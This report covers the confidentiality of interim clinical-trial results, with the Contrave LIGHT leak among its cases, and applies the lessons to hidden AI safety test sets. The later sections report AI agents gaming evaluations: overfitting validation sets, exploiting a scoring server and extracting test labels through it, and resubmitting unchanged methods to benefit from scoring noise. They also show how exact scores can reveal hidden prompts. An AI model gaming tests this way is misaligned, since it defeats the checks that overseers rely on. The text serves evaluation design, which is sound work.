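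### What "continue as designed" reveals

Sponsors can learn little about the interim results from a recommendation to continue. At the third of five looks under the O'Brien-Fleming-type rule described earlier, the boundary for Z is 2.68, so the committee sends the same report for a promising drug with a Z of 2.5 as for a useless one with a Z of 0. The committee may also recommend continuing after Z has crossed the boundary, if it wants more evidence about side effects.

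A committee's recommendation to continue still gives the sponsor some information, and more of it as the trial goes on. Suppose a sponsor initially thinks the drug is equally likely to work as well as the designers hoped or to do nothing. The trial has 90% power and five equally spaced looks at the data. The committee always stops the trial when the test statistic Z crosses the efficacy boundary and never stops it for futility. An effective drug is more likely than a useless one to have crossed the boundary already, so each "continue" should lower the sponsor's confidence that the drug works.

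| Look after which the trial continues | Chance of continuing this far if the drug works | Chance if it does nothing | Sponsor's confidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | almost 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 99.9% | 47% |
| 3 | 55% | 99.2% | 36% |
| 4 | 25% | 97.6% | 21% |

The choice of boundary therefore affects secrecy as well as error. Pocock-type boundaries make early stopping easier, so a decision to continue after the second look would lower the sponsor's confidence to about 34%, compared with 47% in the table. A futility rule has the opposite effect on confidence, because continuing then also suggests that the results are not hopeless.

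A pass or fail on the 500-prompt safety test is much more informative. Suppose a developer thinks a model's true failure rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%. After a pass, the developer should be about 97% confident that the rate is 0.5%, and after a fail, only about 10%.

Changing a trial can reveal more about its interim results than deciding to continue it does. Some adaptive designs recalculate the number of patients from the effect observed so far. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so if the target rose from 400 patients to 1,600, anyone who knew the formula could work out that the drug was doing half as well as expected. The E20 draft contains several remedies. Designers can allow only a few possible sample sizes, so that a wide range of results leads to the same change. They can also keep the formula in a confidential appendix to the charter,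 or tell hospitals only that the trial has not yet reached its target, without giving the new total.

### Why the boundary does not decide

Committees treat a stopping boundary as a guideline because it reflects only the evidence on one main outcome, and they also have to consider side effects, data quality and news from other trials. For example, if a drug has clearly reduced strokes but may be damaging the liver, the committee may want to continue until it can judge whether the benefit outweighs the harm. The FDA expects sponsors to tell committees to use their own judgement in such cases.

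A committee can continue a trial after Z has crossed the boundary without increasing the chance of a false positive, because crossing it was already enough to claim success. But if the committee stops for benefit before Z reaches the boundary, a useless drug gets an extra chance to succeed, and FDA warns that the total alpha then no longer holds.

Committees also need less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. A trend too weak to show that a drug saves lives may be strong enough to stop the trial if it points towards harm. But a committee that compares dozens of kinds of side effect will probably find a difference in some of them by chance, and no formula can determine in advance which unexpected harms it should take seriously.

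The committee only makes a recommendation. The sponsor decides whether to stop the trial, and FDA rarely tells the sponsor which choice to make.

### When sponsors may see interim results

Committees most often disclose interim results when they recommend stopping a trial, because the sponsor needs evidence for such a large decision. Under the E20 draft, the committee may then share the main results on benefits and harms with designated staff outside the trial team. The sponsor might reject the recommendation and continue the trial, so FDA suggests limiting who receives the data until the sponsor has decided.

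Sponsors may also learn some interim results when patients are at risk. If the committee finds that a drug is causing serious harm in some patients, it may recommend a lower dose, extra screening or new warnings to everyone in the trial. The sponsor must investigate whether the finding counts as a serious and unexpected reaction to the drug and, if it does, report it to FDA and the trial's doctors, even though the report reveals part of the interim results. Some trials of very toxic treatments also let the sponsor monitor safety data by treatment group throughout, if the trial's plan explains why. A separate safety team may do this monitoring, and under the 2024 draft it should not see whether the drug is effective.

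The third exception is planning. A company may want to know whether to expand a factory or design another trial before the current one ends. FDA advised against this in 2006 but described how a sponsor with a compelling need could reduce the risk. Companies sometimes set out such arrangements in a data access plan. Under FDA's advice, the sponsor would:

1. Discuss the request with FDA and divide the total alpha among the looks before anyone sees unblinded results.
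2. Work out the least information that would settle the decision.
3. Put written questions to the committee, preferably with yes-or-no answers, and accept only written replies.
4. Give the replies only to staff who need them and keep those staff out of the trial from then on.
5. Ensure that those staff avoid actions from which others could guess the answer.
6. Describe the access, and the steps taken to prevent bias, when reporting the trial's findings.

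The first step is necessary even if the sponsor doesn't intend to stop early. An unexpectedly strong result could make it unethical to keep giving patients the placebo, and without a plan for alpha nobody could say how strong the evidence was. At a public meeting held by FDA (2001), a speaker illustrated the second and third steps. If a sponsor wants to know whether the trial has at least a 60% chance of success, it needs to hear only whether the chance is above or below 60%, not see the data.

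### Should sponsors ever have access?

Supporters of sponsor access point out that the sponsor often knows the drug best. Its staff may know that one hospital's data are unreliable, or that a worrying blood test result also appeared in earlier studies and proved harmless. The sponsor also has a legal duty to monitor safety, and it pays for any delay. If the sponsor waits for the final result before expanding its factory, an effective drug may reach patients later.

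Opponents of sponsor access reply that even a well-meaning sponsor cannot forget interim results it has seen. Every later change to the trial becomes suspect, because the sponsor cannot prove that the results did not influence the change. Opponents also doubt that access helps much with planning, because interim results are imprecise and decisions based on them may turn out badly.

The sponsor's expertise is a weak reason to show it interim results, because its staff can explain unreliable data or earlier studies in the open session and answer the committee's questions without seeing the comparison between treatment groups. Planning is a stronger reason, since the company needs an answer before the trial ends. A single yes-or-no reply limits what the company learns, but the few people who receive it must still keep it confidential. In the LIGHT trial of an obesity drug, interim results became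 public after the sponsor had received them for a limited purpose.

Regulators have not settled whether sponsors may see unblinded comparative data from an ongoing trial. FDA's 2024 draft guidance advises against it and leaves out the agency's earlier advice on access for planning. The E20 draft also recommends that only the committee and its statisticians see such data, but it allows a sponsor to propose limited access if it has a compelling reason. The sponsor would have to record in detail who saw what, so that regulators could check at the end whether the access had compromised the trial.

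## What happened when interim trial results leaked

The best-documented leak of interim results came from LIGHT, a trial of the obesity drug Contrave. Contrave had slightly raised patients' blood pressure and heart rate in earlier trials, and two older obesity drugs had left the market after evidence that they harmed the heart. The FDA therefore told Contrave's developer, Orexigen Therapeutics, to show that the drug did not cause too many heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. AI safety tests are also meant to rule out an unacceptable amount of harm, so LIGHT is a closer parallel to them than a trial of whether a drug works.

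### A trial in two stages

In the LIGHT trial, researchers assigned 8,910 overweight or obese patients at 266 US centres to Contrave or a placebo (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016, *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events*). They counted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and calculated the hazard ratio of Contrave to placebo.

To approve the drug, the FDA required Orexigen to rule out a hazard ratio of 2.0, a doubling of risk, after about 87 events. By the end of the trial, after 378 events, Orexigen had to rule out a ratio of 1.4. As in the 500-prompt test, the null hypothesis each time was that the drug was at least that harmful. Rejecting it required the whole 95% confidence interval (the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data) to lie below the limit, so the estimated ratio could be no higher than 1.31 at the first analysis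 and 1.14 at the last.

The two stages were a compromise between getting a useful drug to patients quickly and checking it thoroughly. Someone at Orexigen had to see the first result to apply for approval. Under a data access plan, the monitoring committee would give it only to a core team that had no part in running the trial. Everyone else at the company was to wait until the trial ended. The FDA also agreed to keep the result confidential.

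The committee released the result to Orexigen in November 2013. Events had occurred in 35 patients on Contrave and 59 on placebo, for a hazard ratio of 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.90). The trial was designed to rule out a doubling of risk, but the result appeared to show a 41% reduction.

### How the result became public

Orexigen later told regulators that it had shared the result with more than 100 people. They included its chief executive, Michael Narachi, according to Evidence-Based Diabetes Management's *From Contrave Saga, Renewed Faith in Trials Built on Trust* (2015). Some worked outside the company.

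*Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (Tashima, 2018), an appeals court opinion in a lawsuit by investors, gives a fuller account. It sets out the investors' allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. The investors alleged that FDA made four executives sign an agreement not to disclose the result again, and that a second data access plan narrowed the group allowed to see interim data. They also alleged that FDA reminded Narachi and a colleague at a meeting in June 2014 that a result based on a quarter of the planned events was likely to change.

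FDA approved Contrave on September 10, 2014, but said that far more people knew the interim result than the application required. It would no longer accept LIGHT as evidence that the drug met the 1.4 limit, and it required a new trial, though it still encouraged Orexigen to finish LIGHT.

By then the result was also in a patent application, which Orexigen had filed in July 2014 with a request for confidentiality. The company later withdrew that request, and the patent office published the application on March 3, 2015. The same day, Orexigen described the result in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and its shares rose 32%, from $5.79 to $7.64.

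Orexigen defended itself by citing its duties to shareholders and to other regulators. The result was commercially important because no new diabetes or obesity drug had yet been shown to protect the heart. John Jenkins, who directed FDA's Office of New Drugs, said publicly that the result was probably false, since a drug that raises blood pressure and heart rate is unlikely to prevent heart attacks.

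### Why the early benefit faded

The planned analysis at half of the expected events was completed on the day Orexigen made its filing. In that analysis, most of the earlier benefit had disappeared. The benefit was even smaller in the final data, collected after the trial ended early.

| Share of planned events | New events, placebo | New events, Contrave | Hazard ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
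| 25% | 59 | 35 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 43 | 55 | 0.88 |
| 64% | 22 | 29 | 0.95 |

The precision of a hazard ratio depends mainly on the number of events. LIGHT had almost 9,000 patients, but its first estimate rested on 94 events. If the drug did nothing, each event would be about equally likely in either group. After 94 events, 95% of estimates would then fall between about 0.67 and 1.50, compared with about 0.82 and 1.22 after 378 events.

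The split of 35 against 59 corresponds to a Z of about 2.5. An O'Brien-Fleming-type rule with a look at that point would have required about 4.3 to claim a benefit, even though a useless drug would have only about a 0.9% chance of a split at least that favourable.

The result also became public because it was so good. If the events had split evenly, Orexigen would have had nothing to patent. Steven Nissen, the Cleveland Clinic cardiologist who chaired LIGHT's steering committee, estimated in 2015 that about a dozen trials had used the same two-stage design. If a dozen drugs with no effect were each tested in a trial of this size, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one would show such a favourable first split. That drug's sponsor would have the most reason to publish. A developer who picks the best of ten checkpoints is subject to the same winner's curse.

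An extreme early result counts for less as more events occur. If the events after the first 94 had split evenly between the two groups, the ratio would have risen to about 0.78 at the halfway point and 0.88 at the end. It rose faster than that because more than half of the events in the second quarter of the trial occurred in patients taking Contrave.

The pattern of events in the first quarter also points to chance. Contrave patients had 24 fewer events than placebo patients, but patients who were still taking their pills or had stopped within the past 30 days accounted for only seven of that difference. A drug is unlikely to prevent deaths in people who no longer take it, yet among patients who had stopped, 12 in the placebo group had died of cardiovascular causes, compared with one in the Contrave group.

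Chance may not fully explain the reversal. In NEJM's *Diet Drug Study Crashes and Burns in the Wake of Leaked Results* (2015), Nissen said nobody could be certain whether it was regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones) or an early sign of long-term harm. A simple test for a difference between the first two quarters gives a p-value of about 1%. That overstates the evidence for a real change, because people chose the comparison after seeing the data. Completing the trial might have settled the question.

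A custodian who reported early results from the 500-prompt test would run the same risk. A model with a true failure rate of 2% has an 8% chance of no failures on the first 125 prompts. Even after that start, it would average 7.5 failures on the remaining 375 and have about a 13% chance of finishing the test with four or fewer.

### The end of LIGHT and the failed replacements

In late March 2015 the steering committee voted unanimously to end the trial. It then spent six weeks negotiating with Orexigen over what to announce. On May 8, Orexigen executives told investors that LIGHT was continuing. Four days later, Orexigen and its partner, Takeda, announced the end of the trial without releasing new results, and the Cleveland Clinic published the halfway figures itself. The clinic's statement, carried in Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study* (2015),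 said the figures did not confirm the benefit claimed in the patent application.

People close to the trial disagreed about whether and when the leak had ruined it. FDA thought sharing the result with more than 100 people was enough to ruin it. Nissen thought the trial could have survived that but not the public filing, because patients who read about a benefit could leave to take the drug, which was already on sale. Darren McGuire, a member of the monitoring committee, believed LIGHT was still producing useful data when it stopped. The committee had expected many patients to drop out after the filing, but the dropout rate didn't change. McGuire's observation covers only dropout over a few months, but it is the most direct evidence available.

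If patients in the placebo group had started taking Contrave, or patients in the Contrave group had stopped, the two groups would have become more alike. Because LIGHT was a safety trial, this would have made it easier for a harmful drug to pass, whereas it makes success harder in a trial of whether a drug works. LIGHT already had this weakness, since only 37.5% of the Contrave group and 26.3% of the placebo group were still taking their pills after a year.

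The last available estimate, at 64% of planned events, had an upper bound of 1.38 even with a strict 99.7% confidence interval. That was just under the second limit of 1.4, but Nissen and colleagues declined to conclude that Contrave had met it. The plan allowed that test only after 378 events, and the trial had ended early for an unplanned reason.

BioWorld reported that the replacement trial was expected to cost $210 million to $215 million. It too ended early, in 2016, and a third trial had not started by November 2019, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2025). In 2023, with no adequate study planned, European regulators opened a review of whether the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks. By July 2024, total use of the drug had reached about 716,000 patient-years.

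Investors sued Orexigen and three of its executives. A district court dismissed the case, but in 2018 the appeals court revived much of it. It found it plausible that Orexigen had misled investors by not telling them that the first result was unreliable, and by implying in May 2015 that LIGHT was still running. It did not accept that Orexigen had a duty to tell investors it had broken the data access plan, but let them revise that claim. Orexigen went bankrupt, and in October 2021 the district court approved a $4.8 million settlement, according to KSF's *Final Approval of $4.8 Million Settlement Granted in Orexigen Securities Litigation*, a notice from the investors' lawyers. Securities law gave shareholders a remedy for misleading statements, but the patients who had volunteered for LIGHT had no part in the case.

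### A leak for profit and a disputed announcement

Sidney Gilman, a neurologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the safety monitoring committee for a mid-stage trial of bapineuzumab, an Alzheimer's drug from Elan and Wyeth. He was also a paid consultant to investors, including Mathew Martoma, a trader at a hedge fund affiliated with SAC Capital. In a complaint filed in 2012, the SEC said that Gilman gave Martoma confidential safety data during the trial and then, in July 2008, its disappointing efficacy results, about two weeks before their public release. The efficacy results were final, so leaking them could no longer change how doctors ran the trial. The fund sold its shares in both companies and bet against them, gaining or saving about $276 million. A jury convicted Martoma in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Gilman testified for the prosecution under an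 agreement that spared him from charges.

The dispute over AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine was different, because the company was entitled to announce its results. On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca said that the vaccine was 79% effective in a trial with more than 32,000 participants, most of them in the United States. The monitoring board, which had seen more recent data, wrote to the company and to the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which was helping to run the trial, that it estimated the effectiveness at between 69% and 74%. The institute made the board's concern public within hours. On March 25, AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%, based on 190 cases of illness, up from 141 in the first announcement.

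The drop from 79% to 76% was small and well within the range of chance. The board objected because the company had chosen older, more favourable data. It was able to object because it had the newer data and could reach a public body that did not need AstraZeneca's permission to speak. LIGHT's steering committee had no such body to turn to. It spent six weeks seeking Orexigen's agreement before the Cleveland Clinic published the less favourable result. During those weeks, doctors prescribing Contrave had only the first result.

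### How often results leak

Nobody has a reliable count of how often data monitoring committees leak interim results. Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and Thabane (2017), in *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board*, reviewed 162 publications and found that 129 were based on their authors' views, 27 were research guidelines and only six were surveys. Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and colleagues (2018), in *Survey of professional views on sharing interim results*, later invited about 3,100 members of two professional societies to say what committees should share, with whom and why. Only 12% replied, and the survey collected opinions about sharing rather than data on leaks.

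Nissen's recollection of one known breach in about a dozen two-stage trials is the closest thing to an estimate of how often breaches occur. That is a rate of 8%, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 38%. Nissen also had some stake in the two-stage design's reputation, because he and Thomas Fleming, who chaired LIGHT's monitoring committee, had proposed it. The figure applies only to trials designed to give the sponsor an interim result. In most trials the sponsor should receive none, and the breach rate could be much lower.

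Known cases are also a biased sample. Orexigen's filing was public, and trades worth hundreds of millions of dollars attract investigators. When a committee member tells a colleague over dinner that a drug looks promising, there is no filing or large trade to reveal it. The known cases can show how results leak and which safeguards have failed, but they can't be used to estimate how often leaks happen.

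### Which safeguard failed

| Route | Example | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised recipients pass the result on | Orexigen, 2013–2014 | The data access plan named a permitted purpose, but Orexigen controlled who saw the result |
| A committee member sells it | Gilman, 2008 | Confidentiality rules and checks for conflicts of interest |
| A legal filing publishes it | Orexigen, March 2015 | A promise of secrecy that the company set against its duties to shareholders |
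| Outsiders infer it from behaviour | Orexigen, spring 2015 | No rule for what a sponsor's actions could reveal |

Leaks by inference are the hardest to document, because people can infer a result without anyone disclosing it. In LIGHT, a patent claim for protecting the heart would have suggested a favourable result even without the numbers. Orexigen's silence about the halfway analysis was also a clue, because a company that has just published a good result and won't discuss the next one gives investors reason to suspect that the next one is worse.

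In the other three cases, someone had promised to keep the result secret and had a strong financial reason to break the promise. Penalties came later, if at all. Orexigen's executives signed a stricter confidentiality agreement after the first breach, and the company published the result anyway. Rules on outside consulting might have kept Gilman off the committee or away from investors. Withholding the result from sponsors is a more dependable safeguard than asking them to keep it secret.

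### Reporting directly to the regulator

Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of FDA, and Bruce Psaty of the University of Washington argued in an editorial that LIGHT could have continued if its leaders had published the halfway result to correct the impression left by the first interim result. In TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks*, Sharfstein suggested preventing a repeat by having those running the trial report interim results directly to FDA, without involving the company.

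LIGHT went wrong when its interim results passed through Orexigen on the way to FDA. FDA's review of Contrave records that Orexigen's own submission included the monitoring committee's closed report, the part with results by treatment group. If the committee had sent that report straight to FDA, Orexigen would have had no result to circulate or patent. FDA received the interim data anyway, so sending it directly would not have given anyone else access.

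Orexigen would still have learned from FDA's approval that the estimate was no higher than 1.31, but that is only weak evidence of a benefit. Suppose the company had thought Contrave was equally likely to have no effect or to cut risk by 41%. A drug with no effect had about a 90% chance of passing the first look, and one that cut risk by 41% was almost certain to pass. Approval would therefore have raised the company's confidence in the benefit only from 50% to about 53%.

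Direct reporting creates practical problems. A company would have to apply for approval without seeing a central part of its own evidence, and FDA would have to ask the committee's statisticians about that part. If FDA refused approval, the company would need enough explanation to decide whether to continue the trial. A company that sells in several countries would also need each regulator to accept the arrangement. European regulators, for example, used the first LIGHT result when they considered the same drug.

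Regulators can also disclose interim results. Before FDA approved the diabetes drug canagliflozin, the agency's outside advisers publicly discussed data from a heart-safety trial that was still running, and the manufacturer later chose to start a second trial. Direct reporting would need a rule that keeps such data out of public meetings. It also would not stop a committee member from selling results, as Gilman did, because the committee would still have them.

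Nissen proposed two milder measures, a ban on showing interim results to executives and a refusal to consider leaked data in applications for new drugs. The ban would have kept the results from Narachi but not from the other recipients. The refusal would not have removed Orexigen's incentive to disclose the data in March 2015, because Contrave was already on sale in the United States and Orexigen wanted the data for a patent. Direct reporting is the stronger remedy in a two-stage trial, because at the first stage the sponsor needs to know only whether its drug has met the limit.

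## How much each returned result teaches the developer

The custodian of a safety test chooses after every query whether to return only a pass or fail, a score, or full transcripts. In clinical trials, the case for withholding results rests mostly on incentives and experience. A custodian with a fixed set of test items can largely calculate how much each option would teach the developer.

### Where alpha spending breaks

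Suppose the custodian of the 500-prompt test wants to allow five queries and keep the total chance of a false clearance at 5%. The custodian can't use the boundaries of a five-look trial unchanged, because those boundaries depend on a known overlap between the data at each look. Pocock's threshold of 1.6% per look keeps the total at 5% only because each look tests the same drug and includes the earlier patients.

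Five submitted models may have five different failure rates, so each query tests a new null hypothesis. All five run on the same prompts, but nobody knows in advance how much their failures will overlap. To be safe, the custodian has to use the union bound, which adds up the models' separate chances of passing.

Adaptive queries create a worse problem, because the binomial formula does not apply to a model whose design depends on the 500 prompts. If a developer patches a model using transcripts of all its failures, the model may then pass with no failures, however strict the pass mark.

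Even pass-or-fail answers can mislead if the custodian treats every query as the first. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated this for updates to medical software. The simulated developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse, and tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases. The developer learned only whether each change was approved, and after an approval made further changes in the same direction. When each test was allowed a 10% error rate, at least one inferior model was approved in 75% of the simulations.

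### When the only answer is "fail"

Now suppose the custodian tells the developer only "fail" after each failed query, and retires the prompts after the first pass. The developer can still adapt, for example by retraining the model or adding a filter after each failure. The total chance of a false clearance nevertheless has a simple limit:

1. The developer's strategy determines the first model, M1, without any information about the hidden prompts.
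2. If M1 passes, the test ends. A second query happens only after the answer "fail", so the strategy determines a single model to submit next, M2. In the same way, it determines M3 after two fails, M4 after three and M5 after four.
3. The developer could therefore have written down the whole list before the custodian drew the prompts. The prompts determine how far down the list the developer gets, but not which models are on it.
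4. The binomial formula therefore applies to every model on the list. If a model's true failure rate is at or above the limit, its chance of passing is at most the allowance for its query, α1 to α5.
5. A false clearance requires at least one such model to pass, so its total chance is at most α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + α5.

The strategy may involve chance, such as the random numbers used in training, or new data that arrive between queries. The argument still holds as long as neither depends on the hidden prompts.

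Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, state the same result for a system that automatically tests each new version of a model. They acknowledge that it may seem counter-intuitive, because "fail" does reveal something about the test set. In the example, it reveals that the model failed on more prompts than the pass mark allows. But any other set of prompts on which the model missed the pass mark would have returned the same "fail", and the developer would have built the same next model. The drawback is that the custodian must give up the prompts after a pass, which may come on the first query.

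Dividing a 5% allowance for false clearance equally among five queries gives 1% each. A model at the 2% limit has a 0.98% chance of three or fewer failures and a 2.8% chance of four or fewer, so the pass mark must drop from four failures to three. The total chance of a false clearance across the five queries is then at most 4.9%. The stricter mark fails more models that are safe enough.

The custodian can set different allowances for different queries, as long as they are fixed in advance. A custodian who expects to need only three queries could allow four failures on the first and three on each of the others, for a total of 4.8%. This is a simple form of alpha spending that counts queries instead of information.

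By the same argument, the earlier 28% bound for ten checkpoints also holds for a developer who adapts after each "fail".

### What an exact score costs

Suppose instead that the first model fails and the custodian returns its number of failures. With a pass mark of three failures, a failing score can be anything from 4 to 500, so the custodian could return any of 497 answers. The developer can plan a different second model for each answer, so the hidden prompts now help determine which second model the custodian tests.

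The simplest way to guarantee at most a 1% chance of a false clearance on the second query is to divide the 1% equally among all 497 possible models, which leaves about 0.002% for each. But a model at the 2% limit has a 0.0041% chance of having no failures, so even a perfect score would not be strong enough evidence to pass.

| What the developer learns when the first model fails | Possible answers | Allowance for each possible second model | Most failures with which the second model can pass |
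|---|---|---|---|
| "Fail" only | 1 | 1% | 3 |
| Whether it failed narrowly or badly | 2 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Which of ten score bands it fell into | 10 | 0.1% | 1 |
| The exact number of failures | 497 | 0.002% | No result passes |
| Which prompts it failed on | About 10^150 | Almost 0 | No result passes |

Dividing by 497 is cruder than necessary, because most of those scores are very unlikely for any given first model. Whatever that model's true failure rate, only about 80 scores have more than a 0.004% chance. A calculation that uses this fact would let a second model pass if it had no failures, but a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only about an 8% chance of having none.

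A developer can use scores to locate failures without seeing any prompts. Suppose a model fails ten prompts, and the developer adds a filter that makes it refuse every question about nerve agents. If the number of failures falls to nine and nothing else has changed, exactly one of the failed prompts was about nerve agents. The developer could narrow down the rest with a few more filters.

Contestants in machine learning competitions could do something similar. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) describes how a contestant with an accurate model could use its overall score to work out a few of the hidden answers with certainty. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017) presents an attack on another scoring rule, log loss, that can work even if the organisers round the scores or calculate them on an unknown part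 of the test set. The paper recommends judging contestants only on examples that have never contributed to a reported score.

### Counting the possible histories

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give the general rule behind these calculations. Let β be the largest chance that an unsafe model passes if the developer chose it without any information about the prompts. Let N be the number of different answers the developer might have received before choosing. Then

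chance of a false clearance ≤ N × β

An answer that fits in k bits can take at most 2^k values, so the bound becomes 2^k × β, which is called a description-length bound. For a series of answers, N is at most the product of the number of values each answer can take.

The developer's strategy determines one model for each of the N possible answers. Each of these models would pass undeservedly on at most a share β of the prompt sets the custodian might have drawn. Whichever answer the developer receives, the resulting model is one of these N, so adding up their shares shows that the strategy leads to an undeserved pass on at most a share Nβ of all the sets.

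*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) represents the developer's strategy as a tree, with a model at each node and a branch for each possible answer. The developer follows only one path, but the bound has to cover every node. If the custodian returns only "fail" and stops at the first pass, the tree for five queries is a single line of five models. If the custodian keeps using the prompts after a pass, each path splits in two after every query, and the tree contains 2^5 − 1 = 31 models.

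Custodians have good reason to keep using the same prompts after a model passes, because new prompts are expensive and the developer will soon have another model. Dividing 5% equally among 31 models leaves 0.16% each, so even the first model could pass with at most one failure. Feng and colleagues loosen this limit with alpha recycling, a method from trial statistics that gives a passing model's share of the 5% to later models.

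Suppose M1 passes. If M1 is unsafe, the false clearance has already happened, and M1's allowance covers it. If M1 is safe enough, no error has occurred, so its allowance is free for later models. The custodian doesn't need to know which is true. With five queries, the custodian could allow three failures until the first pass, two until the second, one until the third and none after that. The chance of any false clearance would be at most 4.96%, almost the same as when the custodian stops at the first pass. That limit covers all five queries, so the custodian needs new prompts once the developer has used all five.

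In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, a developer proposed up to 15 updates, most of them improvements, and tested them on 800 cases. On average, the developer won approval for two updates under equal division, 4.5 under recycling, and 5 and 5.5 under two further methods that also took account of similarities between models. These last two methods recover some of the saving that trials get from the overlap between looks.

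Larger tests can support more feedback, because the number of items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible histories. Renggli and colleagues calculate the number of items needed to check the accuracy of 32 successive models to within five percentage points, with 99.99% reliability. The test needs 2,536 items if the developer hears only "fail" until the first pass, and 6,279 if the custodian reports every pass and fail and continues testing after a pass. Using a fresh test set for every model would require about 81,000 items in total. Checking accuracy to within one point takes 25 times as many items in each case.

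### A guarantee, not a forecast

These bounds hold for every strategy a developer could use, even the most damaging, so they do not predict what a typical developer will do. If a custodian returns an exact score and the next model passes, that model may well be safe, but the bound no longer guarantees a low chance of error.

As in the Kaggle competitions, reusing a test set often does much less damage than it could in the worst case. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) points out that researchers had reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 ImageNet test images, yet the best models also did well on newly collected images.

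In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied validation-set reuse by AI agents doing machine learning research on eight datasets. The agents could query the validation set up to several hundred times and see exact scores. Their models did about as well on a holdout set they had never queried. In other runs, the agents learned only whether each model had improved on the best so far. Their final models did as well on the holdout set as those of agents that saw exact scores, or slightly better.

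This suggests that withholding scores may hinder an honest developer only a little. However, "improved" or "not improved" is more useful feedback than repeated "fail" results, so a developer who is told only "fail" will need good tests of its own.

The same kind of agent overfitted badly when the researchers gave it the validation data and told it to maximise its score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

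Agents can also game a test they can reach only through a scoring server. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had agents submit predictions to a server that returned numerical scores. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully. Anthropic has since reported that its Claude models can extract test labels through such a server. That problems in human competitions have been mild is therefore weak reassurance when AI agents do the tuning, and limiting the number of queries is not enough if each one returns a detailed score.

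### What the calculation assumes

The custodian must draw the prompts independently from the population that matters. Suppose the 500 prompts are 50 questions with ten close variants each, and a model always fails on all ten variants or none. A model that fails on 2% of the questions would have a 36% chance of showing no failures, instead of the 0.0041% chance it would have with 500 independent prompts. Dividing alpha more finely would not help, because every allowance in the calculation would be wrong.

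The test population may also differ from real use. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that test what they learn before storing it, gives a formula for the effect based on total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between two populations. If this distance is one percentage point, a model that fails just under 2% of the time in the test population could fail almost 3% of the time in use.

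The developer must learn nothing beyond the official answer. If the custodian runs the prompts one at a time, stops at the fourth failure to save money and reports "fail" immediately, the timing of the report reveals when that failure occurred. It could occur on any prompt from the 4th to the 500th, so the timing has 497 possible values, as many as there are failing scores. The custodian can prevent this leak by always reporting after the same delay. Offering an extra query because a model came close to passing would also reveal part of the score.

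The prompts and any copies of them must not reach the developer or the training data. Bertran and colleagues point out that a language model may have memorised test items during pretraining, before anyone counted queries, so they did not let their agents use pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet. They suggest newly collected data as a more direct safeguard.

Finally, the custodian must count every query. A developer with a second account, perhaps through a subsidiary, would get ten queries instead of five, and the bound on false clearance would rise from 4.9% to 9.8%. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found a similar weakness in a leaderboard designed to resist repeated submissions. That leaderboard was fairly robust to the number of submissions, but the amount of test data it needed grew in proportion to the number of accounts.

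Rerunning the same model also counts as a new query if its answers or the scoring can vary. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, monitored 1,601 runs by AI research agents and found cheating in 2.4% of them. One common form was resubmitting an unchanged method so that noise in the scoring might raise its score.

### What confidentiality adds

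A custodian can compensate for more feedback by lowering the allowance for each possible model, but only up to a point, because a pass mark can't be stricter than zero failures. A model at the 2% limit has a 0.0041% chance of a perfect score on 500 prompts. A total alpha of 5% can therefore cover at most about 1,200 possible models, even if the custodian requires a perfect score from each. That allows about ten bits of feedback over the life of the test, and a single exact score can use nine of them.

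If the prompts leak, a smaller alpha doesn't help. The developer can train an unsafe model to refuse only those 500 requests, and the model will pass with no failures whether alpha is 5% or 0.005%. Keeping the prompts confidential prevents this and also keeps the number of possible histories small enough for the allowances to cover.

Adding prompts can't replace confidentiality either. In the simple count, each new prompt lets the test support about 0.03 more bits of feedback, and a test with 1,000 prompts would support about 25 bits. But telling the developer whether the model failed on a prompt can reveal a whole bit, so a custodian who returns results prompt by prompt reveals more than this bound allows, however large the test is.

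## Methods for answering many queries from one test set

A developer who is told only that a model failed learns little about how to improve it. Computer science methods called reusable holdouts can answer many adaptive queries (queries chosen in light of earlier answers) on one dataset while limiting how misleading the answers can be.

### Thresholdout

The best-known reusable holdout is Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015. It assumes that the developer has data of its own from the same population as the hidden data. In the 500-prompt example, the developer would have a second set of prompts to read, test on and train on freely. Thresholdout then works as follows:

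1. The custodian chooses a threshold T, such as one percentage point, and a budget B, the number of disagreements the test will tolerate.
2. For each model, the custodian calculates the failure rate on the developer's prompts and on the hidden prompts.
3. The custodian adds random noise to the threshold and checks whether the gap between the two rates exceeds it.
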